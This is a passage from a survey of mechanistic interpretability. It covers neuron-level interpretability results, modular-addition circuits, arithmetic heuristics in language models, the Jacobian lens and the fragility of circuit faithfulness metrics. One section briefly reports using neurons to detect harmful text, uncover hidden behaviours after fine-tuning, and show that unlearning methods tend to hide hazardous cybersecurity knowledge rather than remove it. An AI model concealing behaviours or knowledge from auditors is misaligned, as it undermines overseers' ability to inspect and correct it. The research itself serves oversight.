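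A neuron like this can push the stream strongly in either of two opposite directions, and different texts may trigger each one. It makes sense to study the two directions separately, but doing so affects the 90% figure. A neuron with one clear function when positive and an unrelated clear function when negative counts as two successes, although it would be polysemantic by the older standard.

The figure also depends on how far into the weak activations a researcher looks. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages, steam engines and technology of the period. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a neuron is active on 10,000 tokens in a collection of text. Its activation is between 8 and 10 on 100 tokens about the Titanic, around 3 on 900 about other voyages, and around 0.5 on the remaining 9,000, which cover many subjects.

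| Rule for choosing examples | Tokens examined | Apparent job |
|---|---|---|
| Above half the maximum activation | 100 | The Titanic |
| Top 10% of active tokens | 1,000 | Sea voyages, including the Titanic |
| Every active token | 10,000 | No clear job |

Cammarata thinks that weak activations mostly add related topics rather than arbitrary ones. When he examined small samples more closely and considered only strong activations, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures. But many weak activations together can matter. Anthropic researchers trained models with a nonlinear function designed to discourage superposition, but came to suspect that superposition had survived in the smaller activations.

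Someone also has to decide what counts as one job, such as whether closely related idioms in two languages are one or two. A tool can also make related jobs look unrelated if it examines only the preceding text. This happened with the Titanic neuron, which appeared to have unrelated jobs until Cammarata's team noticed that it was often active when "boat" came next. Cammarata advises against taking the score too seriously, and says he included it because early reviewers felt lost without a number.

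The 90% figure is therefore not comparable with the 1.7% figure from 2023, which came from a different model and measured how well descriptions predicted activations. The 90% figure is a judgement about how many functions each pole has.

### Tests on a newer Qwen model

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests neurons in ways that depend less on such judgements. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model consists of many small blocks called experts. A router selects a few of them for each token, and one more, the shared expert, processes every token.

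For each token, they first kept only the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neuron activations in each layer's chosen experts and set the rest to zero. Removing this 92.2% raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by 2.9%. A researcher who explains the strong activations on a given text will therefore have covered most of what affects the average prediction. The model may still need the removed neurons for other tokens, because a different set can be strong on each one.

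Tigges and colleagues next asked how many functions each neuron has. They traced which earlier parts of the model drive a neuron and which later parts use its output, rather than comparing the texts that activate it, and then grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that was far more important than the rest. For example, one neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

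A procedure that groups cases may find only a few groups in almost anything, so the analysis needs a comparison. Tigges and colleagues include baselines that use random directions instead of neurons. The case for neurons as special units depends on how much neurons differ from random directions, not just on the small number of groups.

Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the team tested the descriptions in three ways:

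- In the detection test, a judge model that saw only the description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- In the simulation test, predicted activations for each token recovered 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron. This result applies to strong activations.
- In the synthesis test, a model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

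Because the detection test uses random text for comparison, a description such as "Colorado" could pass even if the neuron responded to all western states. DeepTech深科技 reports that Cammarata's essay included a harder test. For 200 randomly chosen neurons, agents wrote some passages that should activate the neuron and others that were close in meaning but shouldn't. Where the team could evaluate the description, 76% of the passages meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the others. The descriptions are informative, but they don't always distinguish text that activates a neuron from similar text that doesn't.

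A group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) replied to the sparsity result in detail in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. The group ran a similar test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each had to keep when allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of dense (non-mixture-of-experts) models.

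These counts probably overstate how many neurons a model needs, because the test keeps the neurons with the largest activations, and a better selection method might need fewer. The trend is still a problem for anyone who hopes to understand a large model neuron by neuron, because nobody could follow 286,000 neurons for a single token, even if every one had a clear label.

inneratom-ai also found that the original figure depends on leaving the shared expert out of the count. With its neurons included, Goodfire's procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%. If the test ranks all the neurons together, the model needs 12% of them, so the result is weaker than reported but still fairly sparse.

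The router may also account for some of the neurons' apparent selectivity. If it sends mostly legal text to one expert, the neurons there will look selective even if they would respond to many other things. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

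### Judging neurons by what they add

Two posts from Anthropic approach the question by looking at neurons' outputs. In one of them, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) judge a neuron by both what activates it and what it contributes to the model's output. They put a neuron's output direction into words using the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates directions inside a model into vocabulary.

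One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two subjects have no obvious connection, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model's output towards "John", for John the Ripper and for Saint John. An automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap use this approach to answer three common objections to neurons. The first is that a single neuron is active on unrelated inputs. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. The second is that representations change from layer to layer, so neurons in different layers have nothing in common. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

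They partly accept the remaining objection, that facts are spread over many neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them. However, these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can still understand how the model recalls it. This fits the evidence that parts of a model can compensate for each other, so removing one route to an answer leaves others in place. It supports the decomposition assumption better than the localisation assumption.

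The low rate of unrelated concepts is impressive, but it describes what neurons output, whereas researchers in 2020 were worried about what activates them. A neuron can add only multiples of one fixed direction, so its output was always likely to look more unified than its inputs. Someone who sees the "John" neuron become active knows what it is adding, which is enough to explain why the model said "John". But they don't know whether the text concerns passwords or scripture, so they can't tell from this neuron alone whether the model is discussing hacking.

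*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests neurons on safety tasks. Shone and Dunlap choose neurons by reading their descriptions, the passages that activate them most, and the words associated with their outputs. Unlike training a classifier, this requires no labelled examples. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than trained classifiers. Adding the neurons' output directions to the model's activations steered its behaviour about as well as trained methods.

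Comparing a model's neurons before and after further training also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Shone and Dunlap applied the same comparison to models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Results like these make neurons worth trying first, especially when there are no labelled examples of the behaviour. They don't establish that neurons are the network's real units, since a direction in activation space, such as a neuron, can be useful for detection or steering without being a real unit.

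### Did the networks change, or the definition?

Other researchers responded to Cammarata's essay with both enthusiasm and doubt. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, reports three sceptical responses. Potts, who has defended interpretability against its critics, called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, and worried that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it greatly changed the outlook for interpretability.

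Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% are compatible, because someone could know the main function of nearly every neuron and still have little idea how thousands of them combine to write a paragraph or carry out a plan. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken his claims too far, and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. In a 2026 post, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters adds that the results may depend on the text used in the tests.

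The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during talks about acquiring or partnering with Goodfire. This commercial interest makes outside checks of the findings more valuable, though it is no reason to reject them.

Much of the apparent progress since 2023 comes from a change in what counts as understanding a neuron:

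| Study | Model | What counts in a neuron's favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | One-layer model | A rater can form a good hypothesis about it | Median score of 0 out of 14 |
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 | A description predicts its activations | About 1.7% of neurons |
| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | Each pole has one main job, with related offshoots allowed | About 90% of poles |
| Tigges and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | It has one mode, or one that matters far more than the rest | Most neurons |
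| Shone and Dunlap | Open models, including Llama 3.1 8B | It doesn't add two unrelated concepts at once | About 99% of sampled cases or more |

The newer standards are more lenient in some respects, but they are not arbitrary. Strong activations account for most of the effect in the model that Tigges and colleagues tested, and a neuron's effect on later layers is surely part of its function. The older standards were also biased, because they were based on whether a neuron's inputs looked alike to a person. Changing the definition is harmless if everyone knows about it, but quoting the new percentage as an answer to the old question is misleading.

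The models and the tools changed as well. The retrained vision network is good evidence that architecture matters, because its size and training data stayed the same. The language results have no such control. Running the 2026 agents on GPT-2 and scoring their descriptions by the 2023 measure would show how much of the improvement comes from better tools. Running the 2023 method on a current model would show how much comes from the model.

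The old assumption combined a claim about neurons with a claim about networks in general, and one may be true even if the other is false. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because compression is much more necessary in the stream and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. She also notes that parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simple pieces, found fewer active pieces in the MLPs than there were neurons. If the MLPs contained many more mechanisms than neurons, one would expect it to find more active pieces than neurons.

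If Linsefors is right, the field was wrong to extend its doubts about the residual stream to neurons. The mistake would have been hard for researchers using dictionaries to notice, because even a good reconstruction score doesn't show whether neurons would have worked just as well. That takes a direct comparison, such as the one by Arora and colleagues. Researchers who study an MLP can now start with its neurons and test whether a dictionary does better. In the residual stream, which has no neurons, they still have to choose the directions themselves.

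## Is there a description a person can follow?

Even if every neuron had a label, researchers would still have to explain how thousands of neurons together produce an answer. The legibility assumption is that such an explanation exists in a form people can follow. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's definition of the field includes this assumption, so a network with no such explanation would fall outside the field instead of counting as evidence against the assumption.

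To call a mechanism legible is to make three claims about it. It has a compact description, much shorter than a list of the network's weights or answers. The steps in that description match concepts people have, and a person can hold the whole description in mind. Some of these claims can be true when others are false. For example, a list of a thousand simple rules may be compact and use only familiar ideas but be too long to hold in mind, and a one-line formula may be easy to remember but contain quantities that mean nothing to anyone.

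### Addition on a clock

The best case for legibility is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so 10 plus 3 is 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs for training and the rest for testing.

The network treats numbers as angles. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is 300 degrees and 3 is 90 degrees. They add up to 390 degrees, which is the same direction as 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. The network stores each angle as a pair of coordinates, so it adds angles by using two identities from trigonometry:

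cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 10 + 3 on a 12-hour clock, the calculation would go as follows.

1. The embedding turns 10 into (cos 300°, sin 300°) = (0.5, −0.87) and 3 into (cos 90°, sin 90°) = (0, 1).
2. The attention and MLP layers combine them into (0.5 × 0 + 0.87 × 1, −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1) = (0.87, 0.5), which is the point at 30 degrees.
3. The output matrices compare this point with the point for each possible answer, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 for 1 o'clock, 0.87 for 12 and 2 o'clock, and −1 for 7 o'clock.

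With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, which is too close to be reliable. The network therefore does the calculation on five circles at once, with a different step size on each. In the main network, a step from one number to the next covered 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 of the 113 places on a circle. If the five scores count equally, the right answer totals 5 and the answer one above it totals about −2.

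Several tests support this account. A weighted sum of cosines at the five speeds (or frequencies) explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

The description also helped explain grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but starts to get new ones right only much later. Nanda and colleagues measured the network's error with only the five frequencies present, and again with only those five removed. Both measures changed gradually before the sudden improvement on new pairs, so the general mechanism was already forming by then. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. The measures are therefore little help in detecting a mechanism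 early if nobody has described it yet.

### Similar networks, different algorithms

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some used a different algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, they call the original method the clock and the new one the pizza. Both represent numbers as points on circles, but the pizza averages the points for the two inputs instead of multiplying their coordinates.

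For 10 and 3, the average of (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1) is (0.25, 0.07), which points to 15 degrees. The MLP doubles this angle to 30 degrees, which is 1 o'clock. The average always points either to half the total angle or in the opposite direction, and doubling gives the same result in both cases. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the circle, like slices of a pizza.

The average is also closer to the centre when the two numbers are further apart, which weakens the score of the right answer.

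| Numbers | Angle between them | Clock's score for the right answer | Pizza's score for the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 10 and 3 | 150° | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 and 7 | 180° | 1 | 0 |

A pizza network with a single circle of 12 numbers can't add 1 and 7, because their average is the centre of the circle, and so is the average of 2 and 8, which have a different sum. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but pairs that are nearly opposite are still hard to add. Using several circles helps, because numbers that are opposite on one circle may be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8%, and with three it was 91.4%.

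They also used this weakness to tell the algorithms apart. In a network whose attention weights were fixed, the score of the right answer depended strongly on the difference between the two numbers. On single circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in that network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. A network with ordinary attention behaved more like a clock. Ordinary attention can multiply two inputs, which the clock requires, while the pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily. Changing the strength of attention or the width of the network could switch a network abruptly from one algorithm to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect pizzas in parallel, and others used more complicated methods.

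Even here, part of the explanation was missing at first. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling step by trying every input, without explaining how the MLP does it. The paper explains the step as numerical integration, in which the MLP approximates a smooth quantity by adding up many small pieces. This description is compact, but people who pictured a clock are unlikely to have had it in mind.

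The two algorithms are a problem for universality, the claim from 2020 that different networks form similar features and circuits. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) tested this claim on a broader set of tasks that includes modular addition. In each task, a network has to combine two operations, such as rotations or reflections of a shape. They found that networks consistently learned one general algorithm, and they could describe the whole family of circuits that implement it. But the circuits a given network learned, and the order in which it learned them, were arbitrary. They call the evidence for universality mixed.

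*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are also two versions of one algorithm. It compares them to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 7 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. In a similar but approximate way, each frequency in a network narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and the sets overlap at the right answer. In one pizza network, neurons of a certain frequency that responded strongly to a number also responded to the numbers four above and four below it.

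Whether networks converge therefore depends on how abstractly we describe them. At the most abstract level, all successful networks do the same thing, which is add. The remainder account is more informative because it describes intermediate steps, but it omits a difference that affects behaviour. Pizza networks, unlike clock networks, have difficulty with nearly opposite numbers. A researcher who has explained one network can apply the general idea to the next, but has to find out which version it uses before predicting its mistakes.

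### A bag of heuristics

These networks only add, and their designers could list every possible input. Arithmetic in language models is much less tidy. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Using activation patching, they found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, where MLPs in the second half of the model compute the answer. This circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance by their measure.

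Nikankin and colleagues then looked at single neurons. For each of the four operations, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, or 3,200 in all, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. Many of these neurons followed simple rules, which they call heuristics. One was active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of answers in that range. Others were active when, for example, one of the numbers in the problem was even.

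Many weak rules together can identify the answer, even though none of them gives it alone. The first rule below is the one just described, and the other two are invented.

| Rule | Added to 157 | Added to 158 | Added to 168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result is between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The result ends in 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The result is between 140 and 165 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 2 |

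An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons to at least one type of rule. To test whether the rules mattered, Nikankin and colleagues identified the rules that should apply to a given prompt and removed neurons that followed them. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons that followed other rules. This is good evidence because they chose the neurons based on the numbers in the prompt and the right answer, without measuring which neurons mattered for that prompt.

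The rules explained mistakes less well. On average, more neurons applied to the prompts the model got wrong than to those it got right, which is the opposite of what we would expect if mistakes came from too few rules applying. The total push towards the right answer was slightly weaker on the failed prompts, but this is close to restating that the model got them wrong.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) gives a much shorter account of addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which two paths work in parallel. One estimates the answer and the other computes its last digit exactly. For 36 + 59, the first path puts the answer between 88 and 97 and the second gives a last digit of 5, so the answer must be 95.

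The two accounts describe different models, but they may be compatible. Rules about ranges could together supply an estimate, and rules about endings could supply the last digit, so the two-path account might summarize a bag of heuristics. Simon and colleagues defend this kind of summary in their argument for a theory of training. They write that a theory should give up detail to gain insight, since a map as detailed as the world would be useless. But a summary should still be judged by its predictions, especially those about the model's errors.

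Longer sums provide a test. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that most addition mistakes by leading models from 2025 were of two kinds. Either the model shifted one of the numbers sideways, or it got a borderline carry wrong. For example, it might answer 89 to 47 + 32 because it carried a 1 from 7 + 2 = 9. These two kinds made up 87.9% of errors for Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% for GPT-5 and 92.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The carrying errors largely fitted a simple formula. If a model gets each borderline carry wrong with probability p, it gets all the carries right in a sum with n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. With p at 2% and 20 borderline carries, the model would get them all right 67% of the time.

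So a short description can predict where a model will fail without mentioning any of its parts. A good account of the mechanism should explain why borderline carries are the weak point. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) offers a possible start. In the models it studied, activations grouped by the digit about to be written and, within each group, by the carry from the previous column. But the researchers chose digits and carries as variables before examining the activations. Finding them shows that the information is present, but not that the model adds column by column as children do.

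### Mechanism, failure or mess?

A list of heuristics could be a model's real mechanism, or it could be what researchers write down when they have failed to find the mechanism. The list for Llama 3 8B, at 3,200 neurons, is compact compared with a table of memorised answers, which would need about 500,000 entries to cover every addition in which both numbers and the answer are between 0 and 1,000. Most of the rules are also familiar ideas. But nobody could hold 3,200 of them in mind, or work out by hand how they combine on a new prompt.

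The modular networks give a reason to suspect that a list of heuristics can miss a simpler description. Someone studying them one neuron at a time, without the Fourier analysis that revealed the frequencies, could have recorded one neuron that responds to every fourth number, another that responds to every third, and so on. Every entry could have been accurate, and the researcher would still have missed the rotation. Nikankin and colleagues mention earlier work that found Fourier features in language models doing addition, which they consider only part of the picture. They also acknowledge that they defined the types of rule themselves, from patterns people can recognise, so a shorter description that uses less obvious concepts may exist.

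Training doesn't guarantee that such a description exists, though. A language model only has to get sums right often enough to predict text well, and thousands of rough rules may be an easy way to do that. Nikankin and colleagues also found that the rules accumulated gradually during Pythia 6.9B's training, and they saw no sign that the rules replaced another method or were replaced by one.

The list is probably best seen as a true but incomplete description of a messy process. It gives causes that researchers can test, so it still counts as an explanation. That would change if someone found a shorter account that predicted the effects of removing neurons equally well and the model's errors better. The result may also be specific to how these models tokenize numbers. Llama 3 8B turns each number up to 1,000 into one token, and Nikankin and colleagues suggest that models that process digits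 separately might work differently.

### Tools that answer in words

Some tools produce a verbal description of whatever they examine, which builds in the assumption that a good one exists. A language model asked to describe a neuron, for example, will write something even if no phrase fits well. If the description scores poorly, the neuron may do nothing coherent, or it may do something coherent that has no short name.

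A description can also be poor because of the tool used to produce it. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) interprets entries in sparse autoencoders using both the inputs that activate an entry and the outputs it promotes, including effects that appear only after later parts of the model have processed the entry. A tool that measured only direct effects on the output would miss these, so an entry might look meaningless when it isn't.

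The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, translates a model's activations into a ranked list of words. An older tool, the logit lens, does this by applying the model's final unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer. This works poorly in early layers, where the model represents things differently. The Jacobian lens first converts the activation into the form used at the end of the model:

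J(L) = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(L)

scores = unembedding × norm(J(L) × h(L))

The derivative measures how a small change in the residual stream at layer L affects the stream at the end, for the current token and later ones. The researchers averaged it over 1,000 prompts so that it reflects what an activation generally makes the model more likely to output, not just its effect in one context. The second line then scores every token as the model normally does.

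On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed the word "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in later and later layers of Claude Opus 4.5.

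This makes part of the calculation easy to follow. But in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, written at Anthropic's invitation, Neel Nanda says that the lens mostly finds a model's variables rather than its algorithms. It can show that a model reached 21 before 42, but not whether it got 21 by rotation, a bag of heuristics or some other method.

The lens's design also limits what it can find. Anthropic explains that the researchers were looking for internal states that the model could put into words if asked, so getting words from the lens isn't evidence that a model's states are generally verbal. The finding that these states also take part in silent reasoning is more informative, because the design didn't guarantee it.

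The directions the lens picks out never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations, but they are more important than that share suggests. The researchers split the representations of unspoken intermediate steps, such as "spider", into a part the lens could read and a larger part it couldn't. Swapping the readable part changed the answer to the intended one on 61% of prompts, compared with 28% when they swapped the larger part.

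Other computations bypass this readable part. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage whose lines were about the same length, and it broke its own lines at about that length. It must have kept track of the length, but no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties made no difference. When the model was asked how long the lines were, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. Someone who relied on the lens in the first case would have concluded that the model wasn't counting.

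### What the vocabulary and the filters leave out

The lens has one direction for each token, so it can only show single-token concepts. "Prompt injection" appears as two words, which a reader has to put together. The lens also doesn't show how concepts are related, so a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" could fit several different thoughts.

Nanda and two colleagues built the lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, whose vocabulary includes many Chinese phrases. Single tokens meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence" tended to appear on ambiguous text, such as a line that could be either prose or a song. Suppressing them seemed to make the model worse at working out the context. The finding is preliminary, but Nanda suspects that models with mostly English vocabularies have similar states that the lens can't show because no single token expresses them. If so, what researchers can read with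 the lens depends partly on how a developer happened to divide text into tokens.

Sometimes the top words make no sense. The Anthropic researchers offer three possible reasons: noise in the averaging, a concept without a single-token name, or real content that people fail to recognise. They haven't measured how often this happens. The tool may also work less well on some models. *J-Lens*, a forum post about a failed replication on GPT-2, reports that the tool ranked the correct answer lower than the older logit lens did at every layer tested.

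Later versions give cleaner results. *R-lens* changes how the derivatives pass back through the model, which reduces irrelevant words and reveals some concepts that the original missed. Some of the unreadable output therefore came from a fault in the tool rather than from thoughts without words.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which goes further. It sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each, and combines them with learned weights that mostly discard the clusters with poor readouts. It also filters out words judged spurious. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning better than the earlier lenses do. Much of what it removes is therefore probably noise.

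Researchers who discard clusters of activations with poor readouts as noise may also discard content that words don't capture. This would make the tool's output easier to read, but the tool would cover less of what the model represents, and any later estimate of how often the model's states make sense would be too high. Researchers could check for this by reporting how much they discard and testing whether removing those activations from the model changes its behaviour.

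### Legibility as a matter of degree

A researcher can reply that legibility can be measured rather than assumed. They can test how much of a behaviour a description of a given length reproduces, and how well a reader can use the description to predict new cases. Modular addition would score near the top. A description of arithmetic in Llama 3 8B would score well for its familiar steps and badly for its length. A behaviour could also be easy to follow at one level but not at another, for example when three intermediate results appear in order but it is unclear how the model computes each one.

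This is a better position than making legibility part of the field's definition, and it fits the evidence. But it depends on researchers counting their failures. They rarely publish papers about mechanisms that nobody manages to describe, and a filter can remove unreadable results before anyone counts them.

The answer also depends on the reader. The clock is clear to someone who knows trigonometry. No person would read a list of 3,200 rules to the end, but software could search it. People could then ask the software which rules had produced a particular answer, but they would need a way to check its summary.

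## Can the usual tests tell a right explanation from a wrong one?

Researchers usually publish circuits and features with test scores so that they and their readers can check the explanations. A poor score can count against an explanation, but several different explanations of the same behaviour can all score well, and changing a detail of the test can change a score a lot.

The most studied circuit in a language model is in GPT-2 Small. It completes sentences about two people with the name that appears only once. Kevin Wang and colleagues described this indirect-object circuit in 2022 and judged it by its faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Later studies have used many versions of these criteria. Researchers often test claims about features by steering.

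| Test | What researchers do | What they have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Ablate everything outside the circuit and compare the output with the full model's | The ablation removes only what the rest of the model contributes to this task |
| Completeness | Remove the same parts from the circuit and from the full model, and check that both suffer equally | They have tried the combinations that would expose a missing part |
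| Minimality | Remove parts of the circuit and check that it gets worse | A part that the circuit can spare plays no role in the full model |
| Steering effect | Add the feature's direction and see whether behaviour changes as expected | The model normally uses the direction in the same way |

The steering assumption fails, for example, when an intervention wakes a dormant pathway.

All four tests compare outputs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which requires the outputs to match, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the steps of the explanation to match the model's activations layer by layer. For example, a calculator and a child who adds in columns give the same answers to small sums, but an account of how the calculator works would be a poor explanation of how the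 child adds.

### How the ablation changes the score

For the indirect-object circuit, the faithfulness score is

percentage recovered = 100 × (circuit's gap) / (full model's gap)

where the gap is the score of the right name minus the score of the other name in the sentence. Wang and colleagues reported 87%. To get this figure, they replaced the output of each attention head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences that contained three different names.

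Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured the same circuit again and varied the details of the test. The score rose when they ablated the connections between parts instead of the parts themselves. It fell when they took replacement activations from a single other sentence instead of an average, and when they ablated at every token instead of only at the tokens the circuit left out. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, where the circuit favoured the right name by a wider margin than the full model did, and others gave scores below 0%, where it favoured the wrong name.

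Even the order of the arithmetic mattered. Suppose a researcher tests a circuit on two prompts, with these invented gaps:

| | Model's gap | Circuit's gap | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 200% |
| Average the gaps, then take the percentage | 2.25 | 2 | 89% |
| Take the percentages, then average them | – | – | 138% |

Wang and colleagues averaged the gaps before taking the percentage. Taking a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave substantially higher scores. The percentages for single prompts also varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands. Some of these extremes probably come from prompts on which the full model hardly preferred either name, since the formula then divides by a number close to zero. But Miller and colleagues found a wide spread among ordinary prompts too. A circuit can therefore match the model's average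 gap while producing too large a gap on some prompts and too small a gap on others.

Some of these choices have a right answer. If a researcher describes a circuit as a set of connections, the test should ablate connections. Other choices change what the circuit has to do. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer built with Tracr, a compiler that turns a known program into network weights without any training. The program computes the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x, and one connection in the network carries only each token's position.

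- If the researcher ablates this connection with activations from another prompt, nothing changes, because the tokens have the same positions in both prompts. The connection appears not to belong to the circuit.
- If the researcher sets the connection to zero, the position is lost and the network fails. The connection appears essential.

Three automatic methods for finding circuits had previously seemed to fail on this network. They used or approximated the first kind of ablation, while the reference answer was based on the second. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind for both and applied the methods to connections rather than whole parts, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

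The variation in scores is less alarming than it first appears, because some of it comes from researchers asking different questions. A researcher who sets activations to zero is looking for everything the model needs to name the right person, including whatever tells it that a name should come next. A researcher who uses averages over similar sentences takes that last part as given. A percentage alone doesn't show which question the researcher asked. Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven well-known studies and found that no two used the same method. The small circuits that Gao and colleagues later found in weight-sparse models also depend on such a choice, because the team froze the rest of each model at its average activation. A circuit of 12 nodes under that test might need more under another.

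### Published circuits under stricter tests

A faithfulness of 87% is also hard to judge without knowing what score would be good enough. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) replaces the percentage with three pass-or-fail tests.

- Equivalence: on a randomly chosen prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better. Shi and colleagues allowed anything between 40% and 60%.
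- Independence: after the researcher removes the circuit, the performance of what is left should have no relation to the full model's performance.
- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researcher has added to it, which presumably does nothing.

They applied the tests to four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers and two in compiled ones.

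| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continues a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (predicts the next variable name in Python documentation) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (completes a range of years) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that failed every test come from GPT-2 Small, while the induction and docstring circuits come from toy transformers. Shi and colleagues could delete about half the connections in the greater-than circuit and about a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

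Despite these failures, the two GPT-2 circuits are not arbitrary. Both reproduced the model's behaviour better than most random circuits that contained 90% of the model's connections. The passes also call for some caution, because a circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests if the data don't show a difference. A test with too little data would therefore be easy to pass, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real difference.

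Shi and colleagues also tried replacing activations with ones from an altered prompt. For both GPT-2 circuits, replacing the activations in the circuit alone did more damage than replacing them throughout the model. This is strange because, if ablation only removed information, removing more of it couldn't reduce the damage. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge the circuit by.

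Later work has extended both criticisms. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats faithfulness scores and the tests of Shi and colleagues as special cases of a general statistical framework. It also cites a 2025 study in which one automatic circuit-finding method gave different outputs when minor experimental choices changed.

### Many explanations with perfect scores

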